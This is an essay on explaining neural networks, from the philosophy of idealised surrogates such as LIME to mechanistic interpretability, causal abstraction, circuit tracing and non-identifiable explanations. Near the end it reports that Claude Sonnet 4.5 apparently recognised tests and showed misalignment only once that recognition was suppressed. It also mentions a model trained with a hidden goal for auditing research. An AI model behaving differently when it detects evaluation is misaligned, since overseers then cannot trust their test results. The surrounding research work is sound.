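The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas (R is a constant). It assumes that molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. These assumptions hardly matter for one mole of nitrogen at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container. The van der Waals equation, which adds terms for the size and attraction of molecules, gives a pressure within 0.1% of the ideal one. For the same gas squeezed into 0.07 litres, the ideal law gives 356 bar and the van der Waals equation gives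 517 bar. In a thin gas, the false assumption highlights the fact that forces between molecules barely affect the pressure. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods".

Other idealisations leave out things that do make a difference. Angela Potochnik's example is a model of vampire bats, which feed neighbours that have failed to find blood. The model treats sharing as a repeated game between two bats, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real populations are finite and reproduce sexually, and both facts affect how bats evolve. Biologists ignore them because their effects would obscure the pattern they are studying, that bats benefit from sharing in the long run.

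Fleisher applies these ideas to LIME. The target is what Fleisher calls the rationalisation objection, which has three premises:

- P1: The explanation model computes a different function from the black box.
- P2: It sometimes gives different outputs.
- P3: A model with both defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts P1 and P2 but rejects P3, because the ideal gas law has both defects and students still learn something about gases from it. On Fleisher's account, people understand why something happened if they accept information about the causal patterns behind it and can use that information. LIME can supply such information in three ways. It is simple enough to work out with pen and paper. It flags what is unimportant, for example by greying out parts of a photograph, and it focuses on small changes, which an applicant is more likely to be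 able to make.

The comparison with gases is weakest on flagging which factors don't matter. Physicists can work out independently when molecular forces are negligible, but LIME can give a feature zero weight even when it matters. Suppose we fit a linear model to h = 2x₁² + 3x₂ around (0, 0), with both features ranging from −1 to 1 and every point counted equally. x₂ gets a weight of 3, while x₁ gets a weight of 0 because h rises equally as x₁ moves away from 0 in either direction. Yet moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises h by 2. The linear model captures 89% of the variation in h, so the problem is hard to spot from the goodness of fit.

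Fleisher acknowledges that it is easy to make a simple model that is plainly false. Simplicity, flagging and focus are only signs of a good idealisation, and they matter only when the model also predicts well. Fleisher also concedes that successful uses of these methods may be rare now. The argument therefore shows that falsehood alone does not disqualify an explanation, but whether a particular LIME explanation is good is still an empirical question.

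### Must what one understands be true?

Epistemologists call the requirement that an explanation be true *factivity*. Jonathan Kvanvig, who largely accepts it, says that idealised models give understanding only "in an honorific sense". Elgin rejects it and requires only that a model be "true enough" for its purpose. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe a dilemma for neural networks, summarized by Oh, in which a wholly true account of a large network is too complex for people to grasp, and any account they can grasp contains false simplifications.

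The two camps disagree less if we separate a model from the claims that people draw from it. The ideal gas model falsely assumes that molecules take up no room, but people can draw from it the true claim that the size of the molecules hardly affects the pressure of a thin gas. Similarly, LIME's linear model is a false picture of the network, but an applicant may conclude from it only that a slightly higher income would raise the score. The bank can test that claim by changing only the income and running the network again. A factivist could accept the claim as understanding if it passed the test, and a non-factivist should still want it tested.

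Páez is a non-factivist and prefers surrogates that cover the whole network, such as short decision trees. In the paper on toy surrogates, Páez compares these surrogates to the toy models of science, which are very simple and highly idealised. The comparison has limits, because physicists often hope to replace a simplification once they have better mathematics or faster computers, whereas adding all the missing detail to a surrogate would turn it back into the network. Páez also denies that surrogates are minimal models, which keep only the true difference-makers. There should be one correct set of these, but many different surrogates can be equally accurate.

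In the last step, Páez infers from the variety of surrogates that there is no "ground truth" for them to match. This is questionable because the network computes a definite function, and someone who can query it can often find an input on which two surrogates disagree and compare both with the network's output. Equal scores on one test set may only mean that nobody has looked for such an input.

Páez's standard for understanding is practical, in that people understand a system if they can use it, change its output and say what it would do in other circumstances. An advantage of this standard is that researchers can measure it. In a study of diabetes prediction by Bastani and colleagues, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with a decision tree than with a list of rules. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people who saw only counterfactual explanations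 did no better than people who saw none. Rules helped people identify the decisive factor in a case, but not predict the system's advice in new situations. Páez takes this as support for global rules over local explanations, but people's inability to predict new advice counts against rules by Páez's own standard. Such evidence is also scarce. A survey that Páez cites found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations had tested them on users.

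### When does an idealisation earn its place?

An idealisation can also mislead. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped it. Sullivan asks what separates this case from the gas law, since both contain falsehoods, and proposes a four-step evaluation called SIDEs (short for "separating idealisations from deceptive explanations"):

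1. **Purpose.** Decide what the explanation is for. An applicant may want to understand the decision, or may want *recourse*, which is advice on how to get a different one.
2. **Idealisation practice.** State how the method simplifies, and why this suits the purpose. Sullivan assumes for the sake of argument that explanation methods practise minimalist idealisation, which distorts only what makes no difference.
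3. **Ideals and rules.** Turn the values behind the practice into a test that a method could fail.
4. **User-facing explanation.** Find out whether users understand the purpose and limits of what they see.

An idealisation succeeds if it meets the standard at each step and the steps fit together. For the third step Sullivan considers three possible rules, where b is the black box and e is the explanation model:

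- *Map*: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- *Elimination*: if one removes any of the features that e treats as irrelevant, b still gives the same decision.
- *Prob*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

Feature-importance methods such as LIME and SHAP fail *map*, because even the best method in tests by Lakkaraju and colleagues agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests *elimination* directly, but it is easy to hide an important feature from LIME and SHAP, which Sullivan takes as a sign that they don't reliably satisfy it. Sullivan concludes that idealisation failure is common, at least if these methods aim at minimalist idealisation.

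*Map* seems too strict, however. Even the ideal gas law would fail its standard, because the law gives the wrong pressure for a highly compressed gas. A fairer rule would require agreement over a stated range of inputs. A surrogate that agreed with the model on 85% of ordinary applicants would still be poor, since it would be wrong about roughly one in seven.

*Elimination* has the opposite weakness. The bank's letter treats the applicant's time as a customer as irrelevant, and it passes because the network still refuses the applicant over the debt when that feature is removed. But a letter that cited only time as a customer would also pass, because the network would still refuse the applicant if the debt were removed instead. The rule can show that a reason is enough for the decision, but not that it is the only one. Its users must also decide what "removing" a feature means, a choice that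 SHAP leaves open too.

Sullivan objects that developers often present counterfactual methods as both explaining a decision and advising the applicant, although these purposes can conflict. If gender made the largest difference to the decision, an honest explanation has to mention it, but useful advice has to leave it out because the applicant can't act on it. Advice also has to account for how things are connected outside the network. Paying off debts while keeping savings may improve the network's decision, but few applicants can do both. Sullivan cites a review by Karimi and colleagues, who found that most work on recourse does not aim for a causal model of such connections. Sullivan thinks that another method, which Karimi and other colleagues designed to work with imperfect causal knowledge, might succeed.

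One remedy is to use several explanations instead of relying on one. Chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond because each captures something the other misses, and an auditor could do the same with LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals. This offers some protection against manipulation, since Slack and colleagues found that attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But nobody has a rule for combining explanations that conflict, and several explanations can overwhelm a user. Sullivan therefore expects this remedy to be more useful to engineers than to applicants.

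### Would the whole truth be an explanation?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable. In their view, complexity may make an explanation harder to follow but doesn't stop it from being one. Their clearest case uses Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological account, in which general laws and particular facts together logically imply the event to be explained. For an image classifier, the explanation lists every weight and connection, the values of the input image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. The classification then follows by arithmetic. They make similar claims for an account based on statistical laws and for two based on causes and mechanisms.

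Páez replies that none of the four accounts fits. The objections differ in strength:

- Hempel required laws to be general, and a list of one network's weights is a collection of particular facts. This is a serious objection to the deductive-nomological version.
- Many different settings of the weights can be equally accurate, so nobody can verify which one produced an output. This confuses two things. The training data may not single out one setting, but the bank runs a particular one and can print it.
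- Causal explanations need physical processes, and a network only passes numbers from node to node. This depends on whether the steps of a computation can be causes. Researchers who switch off part of a network to see how its output changes assume that they can.

Räz argues that even if a list of weights fits Hempel's account, it may not be a good explanation, because philosophers have long known of bad explanations that fit it. For example, the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun imply the pole's height, but they don't explain why the pole is that tall. The dispute is also partly about words, because Erasmus and colleagues say they are not judging how good an explanation is, whereas Páez cares mainly about whether anyone can use it.

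LIME's linear model is partly false but easy to grasp, whereas nobody can grasp the list of weights, which is true. Räz thinks that an explanation has to be both factual and graspable, and that this creates two threats to its objectivity. One is subjectivity, because if an explanation is good whenever it satisfies its audience, an applicant could reject any true answer or accept any flattering one. In science, the judgement of a whole community reduces this danger. The other is the loss of factivity, since people usually have to simplify an explanation to make it graspable.

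Räz doubts that anyone can avoid either threat completely, and asks that people at least label idealisations as such. But later authors tend to drop the labels when they reuse an explanation. An expert could instead tell each applicant what the simple version leaves out, but that would cost far more than sending a standard letter.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Oh defends explanation methods on different grounds, and only for scientific uses of models that learn from labelled examples. Scientists often care less about the network than about the phenomenon it predicts. Oh argues that an imperfect explanation can help them if it leads to testable claims and they state its limits. Oh calls this idea "bounded factivity".

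The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue. Most research on the disease concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin, but explanation methods showed that the best network relied instead on other cells and on nerve structures. The methods also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue and, controlling for age, sex and body mass index, found that islets (clusters of hormone-producing cells) lay significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

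This is a good case for using explanations to generate hypotheses. But the measurements supported the finding about islets, and would have done so even if the explanation had misdescribed the network. The example therefore provides little evidence about whether such explanations are true of networks. Oh also acknowledges relying on a single case study and offering no measurable criterion for when the limits of an explanation are tight enough.

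Oh points out in reply to Rudin that readable models are simplifications too, since they only approximate the world. Räz similarly notes that a readable model that predicts less well has lost a kind of factivity. This reply is fair when the question is about disease, but less convincing when it is about why a lender's system refused a loan. A surrogate can be wrong about who will repay and about why the system refused a given applicant. A readable model may also be wrong about who will repay, but anyone who reads it correctly can see why it refused the applicant.

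### One refusal, several verdicts

By the standard of Erasmus and colleagues, the bank that sent the letter about debt could explain its refusal by sending the applicant every weight in the network and all the arithmetic. Páez would prefer a decision tree with two questions, one about debt and one about how long the applicant has been a customer. Asking the applicant what would happen if they paid off their debts would test whether they had understood. Someone who had read only the letter would wrongly expect the network to approve the loan.

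On Fleisher's account, the letter reports a real pattern, because debt decides the outcome for customers of more than two years, but this applicant can't use the pattern to get a different result. Under Sullivan's framework, the verdict depends on the purpose. The letter passes the elimination test as an account of why the network refused, but it fails as advice, because paying off the debts would change nothing until the applicant had been a customer for two years. A counterfactual method would do better here, because it would have to mention both changes needed to reverse the decision.

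Räz would let the applicant ask why the bank uses this network at all. Asking which changes would reverse the decision takes the network for granted. Rudin would have the bank replace it with readable rules, which seems the best policy for loans whenever the rules predict as well as the network. The bank would then know its own reasons, but it would still have to report them. If it used both rules openly but printed only one in its letters, it would mislead this applicant just as badly.

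## What must a model of a network's inner mechanism get right?

Even if the two rules about debt and time as a customer match the bank's network on every applicant tried, the network may reach its decisions in some other way. An engineer who wants to remove one rule needs to know whether some part of the network works out that rule's condition separately. To find out, the engineer has to examine what the network computes between input and output.

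### Parts, activities and circuits

Philosophers of science call an explanation mechanistic if it identifies the parts of a system and shows how their organisation and activities produce the phenomenon. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates this with a metal rod that expands when heated. The mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them, so the rod gets longer. An explanation that only cites the law that all metals expand when heated is not mechanistic, because it leaves out how the expansion happens.

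Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to give this kind of account of a trained network. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels of description for an information-processing system. The implementation level covers the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them, and engineers know essentially everything about it. The computational level covers what the system is for. The algorithmic level lies between them and covers the intermediate quantities the system computes and the order in which it computes them. This level is the missing part of the account, and it is mostly what researchers want to know.

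Researchers usually look for a network's mechanism in a *circuit*, which *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) defines as a subgraph of the network that implements an algorithm people can understand. In GPT-2 small, an early language model that many researchers use for practice, the full graph could consist of 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 MLP layers, which process the information at each word. *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections between these components and notes that the modeller chooses the components. Using single neurons instead would give a much larger graph. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) adds that a connection may matter at one position in a sentence and not at another, so a circuit that treats all positions alike can be needlessly large.

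To test a circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and measure how much the network's prediction changes. If the prediction barely changes, they call the circuit faithful. This shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but researchers can find the right parts and still be wrong about what those parts compute.

### Swapping internal states

*Causal abstraction* is a stricter standard. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable inside the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching state inside the network. An *alignment map* specifies which network states match which values of the variable.

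Take a small network with three inputs, each 0 or 1. The hypothesis is that it computes "(a and b) or c" by first working out H = a and b. According to the alignment map, H is 1 when a certain neuron is active and 0 when it is not. One test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1,0,0). Here H is 0 and the output is 0.
2. Run it on a source input, (1,1,0), and record the state of the neuron. Here H is 1.
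3. Run the base input again, but put the recorded state into the neuron.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's. With H = 1 and c = 0, the algorithm gives 1, so the output should change from 0 to 1.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network if IIA is 100% and is an approximation if it is lower.

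The test can detect differences that ordinary testing misses. "(a and b) or c" is equivalent to "(a or c) and (b or c)", so a second network could have one neuron, P, for "a or c" and another, Q, for "b or c", and still give the right output for all eight inputs. Suppose researchers mistake P for H and make the swap above. P is 1 for both inputs, so the swap changes nothing, and the hypothesis fails because the output stays at 0 instead of changing to the predicted 1.

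There are 8 × 8 = 64 ways to choose a base and a source. The table gives the IIA over all of them and over the 12 in which the output should change:

| What the swapped neuron does | All 64 swaps | The 12 swaps that should change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Computes a and b | 100% | 100% |
| Computes a or c | 69% | 33% |
| Has no effect on the output | 81% | 0% |

A neuron that does nothing scores 81%, because the algorithm predicts no change in most swaps. A high IIA therefore means little unless we know what a useless neuron would score. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that IIA is just input-output accuracy when the base and the source are always the same input. In that case, all three neurons in the table would score 100%.

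In large networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Distributed Alignment Search looks for a rotation of the network's activity in which the variable occupies a few coordinates, then swaps the values of those coordinates between inputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) counts an algorithm as a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment, which is a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activity. If the search can choose among very flexible maps, several incompatible algorithms could pass.

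### Replacement models

When a network has only three inputs, researchers can guess its algorithm and test the guess. They often don't know which variables to look for in a large language model, and single neurons help little because most respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network whose parts are easier to interpret and traced the computation there.

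Their *replacement model* keeps the original's attention layers but substitutes a "cross-layer transcoder" for its MLP layers. The transcoder consists of *features*, artificial neurons that mostly stay inactive and often respond to a recognisable concept. If x_k is the original's internal state on entering layer k, the features of that layer have activations

a_k = JumpReLU(W_k x_k)

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The features in a layer contribute to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones, so the estimate of the MLP output m_ℓ in layer ℓ is

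m̂_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

Training adjusts the matrices W and D to make the squared differences between m̂ and m small, and it penalizes having many features active at once. It does not directly reward readability. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, had 30 million features. On average, about 235 of them were active on each *token* (a word or word fragment).

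On a small 18-layer model, the substitute agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50% of cases. The test left out easy tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on a narrow set of prompts, so the two figures are not comparable.

Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a *local* replacement model with two changes. They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier ones, at the values they had in the original. They also add an error term to each layer:

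e_ℓ = m_ℓ − m̂_ℓ

Since m̂_ℓ + e_ℓ = m_ℓ, the local model reproduces the original exactly on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that always gave zero would match just as well, because e_ℓ would then equal m_ℓ.

The researchers then draw an *attribution graph* of the local model. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The value of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. With attention fixed, these values add up to the second feature's input. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about 20% of the behaviour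 explained.

### Checking the graph against the original

The best-known graph, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A parallel shortcut bypasses Texas. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on Haiku itself by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

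This is the same kind of test as the swap of H. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that biologists study to learn about people, because conclusions about a substitute carry over only if it resembles the original. But the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, so this check is partly independent of the substitute. The paper adds that the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder. The result is good evidence that something in Haiku works like a variable for the state, but weaker evidence that the transcoder has divided Haiku's activity in the right places.

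Another test gave a more mixed result. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, which is consistent with adding 9 to 9 in the last place. But suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, when adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The separate pathways seem real, but nobody could have derived the exact answers from the diagram.

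Ameisen and colleagues also compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made identical changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Some apparent confirmations are trivial because the procedure fixes what happens in the layers where the researchers intervene. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's answers.

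The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from those successes. Many of the failures occur because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why Haiku attended to that word, which is the interesting part. In other cases the error terms dominate. When a request for malware was disguised with erratic spelling and capitals, almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

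### Matching the outputs or matching the steps

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where it also follows the same steps. This is much like the distinction between external and internal fidelity for surrogates. The formula "(a and b) or c" is behaviourally faithful to both of the small networks above, but an explanation that works it out through H is explanatorily faithful only to the network that computes H.

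The paper's formal definition requires the intermediate states given by the explanation to match the network's activations, layer by layer, on a stated range of inputs. This seems too weak, because a local replacement model has the same activations as the original on its own prompt, yet Ameisen and colleagues stress that the replacement may work by different mechanisms and that the difference appears only when someone disturbs both models. Elsewhere the paper requires the causal structure to match at every stage, which is better because it covers what would happen after a change.

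Both versions assume that the network contains something for an explanation to match. The paper argues that a network can handle new cases only if it has picked up regularities in its training data, and that these regularities leave structure inside it. It calls the ideal description of this structure the "ur-explanation" and holds that researchers can extract it. This gives a reply to Páez, who denied that surrogates have any ground truth to match.

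The argument makes it plausible that a network has structure to find, but that structure may be untidy, and a faithful explanation would then have to be equally untidy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. The way Haiku adds numbers is a mild example, since it combines several rough methods where a person would use one procedure.

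People might also be unable to understand a network's mechanism, because it could rely on "alien concepts" that matter to the computation but that no human could grasp. The paper therefore formulates a *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the network's behaviour, given enough time and good tools. In the weak version, this is true only for most of the important behaviour.

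The paper presents both versions, without argument, as conjectures that the field needs, and says that a convincing disproof of even the weak one should make researchers reconsider their direction. Both are hard to test because they refer to an "explanatory complexity class" that nobody has yet defined. The success rate of one in four is at most weak evidence against them, because many of the failures come from known gaps in the method. The successes also provide little support, since researchers tend to publish the graphs they can read.

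### Can mathematics have a mechanism?

Some philosophers object to the word "causal". Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that a trained model is an abstract object. It approximates a mathematical function, and it is also software, a specification that many different computers can run. The specification stays the same even if one of those computers malfunctions. Abstract objects don't cause anything, so on this view explanations of trained models are not, strictly speaking, causal.

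Buijsman thinks such explanations can survive, because the output still depends on the input and the internal states, and one can ask what the output would have been if a state had been different. James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, set out four conditions for an intervention, including that it must override whatever normally sets the variable and must affect the outcome only through that variable. Buijsman argues that changes to a trained model meet all four once the word "cause" is removed from the conditions. Mechanistic accounts can survive too, with mathematical "operations" in place of physical activities.

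If an explanation doesn't rely on causes, something else must determine its direction. It may be true that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's debt had been 5,000 lower. With a precise enough measure of the closest alternative, it may be equally true that the debt would have been 5,000 lower if the bank had approved the loan. Yet the debt explains the refusal, not the other way round. Buijsman answers that any computer running the model has to process the input before it produces the output. Changing the output by hand leaves the input as it was.

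One reply is that interpretability researchers experiment on running systems. When they swap a neuron's state, they change electrical charges in a chip, which physically causes a different output. Erasmus and colleagues describe networks this way. Buijsman accepts that the chip contains causes but holds that people want to explain the model, which is the same on every chip. The two descriptions give the same result for every swap as long as the computer works properly, so the dispute hardly affects how anyone should test a circuit.

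Ayonrinde and Jaburi require mechanistic explanations to be "ontic", which they define as consisting of real, physical entities. But they also describe networks as inherently abstract, so the requirement, taken literally, would rule out every explanation in the field. The looser definition in their companion paper avoids this problem.

### From complete maps to useful answers

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering of networks. The team was disappointed with its own progress and that of others. Attempts to break a network's activity into readable features left errors that showed no sign of going away. Networks also "self-repair": when researchers disable one part, others compensate, so a component can matter even if removing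 it changes little. Modern systems also take many steps and use outside tools, which makes the algorithm much more complex than that of a single prediction.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, relatives of the transcoder that rebuild a network's activity from a few features at a time. It improved their reconstruction scores but could not say what a better score made possible. It learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, the team expected classifiers built on readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concluded that these tools are good for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

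Nanda's main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activity as it ran. The measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%, and the researchers did not need a complete circuit to get this result.

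The example supports simple methods for changing behaviour, but it also shows why understanding mechanisms still matters. The 8% is a better estimate only if the subtraction removed the model's recognition of tests and did little else. Ruling out side effects, which Google DeepMind calls a core difficulty, requires some knowledge of what the altered activity does.

The team now judges its methods by *proxy tasks*, measurable problems on current models that stand in for the problems it expects later. It recommends trying the simplest tools first. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about becoming a convert to probes, small classifiers that detect a property from a network's internal activity. A probe can detect a property without showing how the network uses it.

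Leo Gao and other researchers still want a full understanding of networks from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between this "ambitious" approach and the pragmatic one. Nanda's team regards the ambitious approach as one bet among several, and thinks it should also be judged by its results on practical tasks.

Tasks with a known answer can test understanding directly. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who had not been told the goal, tried to discover it. Researchers have no known answer to check against when nobody planted the model's goals.

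## Can several incompatible accounts of one network all pass the tests?

When researchers don't already know a network's mechanism, they have to judge a proposed one by testing, for example, whether the circuit reproduces the network's outputs and whether swapping internal states has the predicted effects. Passing these tests is good evidence for an account only if rival accounts would fail them, and sometimes rivals pass too. *Evaluating Explanations* describes how Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, both of which looked valid.

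### When do two explanations conflict?

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data can determine its value. Suppose y = (p + q)x, and measurements show that y is always 5 times x. Then p + q must be 5, but p could be 2, 4 or any other number, and further measurements of x and y would not narrow it down. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to networks. An explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted criteria.

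Two explanations can differ without conflicting. For example, we can say that Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a last digit with a rough estimate of the sum, or by doing a long series of matrix multiplications, and both descriptions can be true. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations *incompatible* only if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

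### Every explanation of a tiny network

Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute it. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, which they did in two ways.

In one search that started from circuits, researchers tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", whose values fit the neuron's activity. The 85 circuits had 45,543 complete interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

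The other search started from algorithms. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)". For two of these algorithms, the researchers searched for neurons that could correspond to each intermediate gate. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, not counting any that a broader mapping already covered. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the interchange interventions could not establish which algorithm the network used or where.

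The figure of 45,543 exaggerates how much the interpretations disagree. For another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. One neuron in that circuit has three levels of activity, but an interpretation may give it only two values. Its meaning therefore depends on where one puts the cutoff:

| Inputs | Neuron's activity | Cutoff at −0.003: "not both" | Cutoff at 0.321: "neither" |
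|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |

Many of the 24 interpretations also agree on every neuron's value for every input and differ only on combinations of values that never occur. Removing these duplicates leaves six, all of which come from reducing three levels to two. A single three-valued interpretation could replace them. The whole network would still not be identifiable, because it contains 59 perfect circuits. The search also left out gates spread over several neurons, which would add more interpretations.

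As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. These medians leave out networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models are much bigger but also do far more tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate these trends to them.

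Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too large to search completely, so they searched only the last part, with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue through each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits unless the earlier layers contain none, in which case it has none either. The part they searched has 21 connections, compared with 18 in the XOR network, so the result is better evidence that the problem persists with real images than that it persists in larger networks.

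*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined pretrained language models from three families. For each question, it tested every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would normally report. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Large models thus seem to have the problem too.

### Any algorithm fits any network

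The XOR study matched algorithms to neurons directly. Researchers who study larger networks usually allow a more flexible alignment map, such as a rotation of the network's activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that some map then gives an IIA of 100% for any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

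1. One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different internal states.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
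5. The network solves the same task as the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding.

A network that computes "(a and b) or c" illustrates the proof. Suppose we want to show that it first computes H = "a and b". Since no layer loses information, each layer's state determines the whole input. A map can therefore rewrite that state as two numbers, u and v, each of which encodes all three inputs. We then declare that the network stores H in u.

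Suppose the base input is (1,0,0) and the source input is (1,1,0), and we take u from the source but keep v from the base. No ordinary input produces this pair, because u and v encode different inputs, so we can choose which network state it represents. Here u gives H = 1 and v gives c = 0, so the algorithm predicts an output of 1. We choose an unused state that makes the network output 1, and do the same for every other mismatched pair. We never run out of states, because there are more real numbers than items in any list. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

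The rival hypothesis, that the network first computes P = a or c and Q = b or c, also passes. This time u stands for P. After the same swap, P is 1 and Q is 0, so the hypothesis predicts an output of 0. We therefore build a second map that sends the pair to a state that gives 0. Both hypotheses now score 100%, but neither score is evidence about the network, because we wrote the predictions into the maps.

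### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them, using reversible neural networks as maps. One task was to complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name, Juana. The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

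They tested this algorithm on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet the flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task, because an untrained network does not. The maps, trained on a million swaps, had probably learned the task themselves.

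Other results show the limits of this. On a simpler network, no map scored much above 50% for an algorithm whose internal variable copied part of the input. When trained on only 1,000 examples, a map could fit them almost perfectly, apparently by memorising them.

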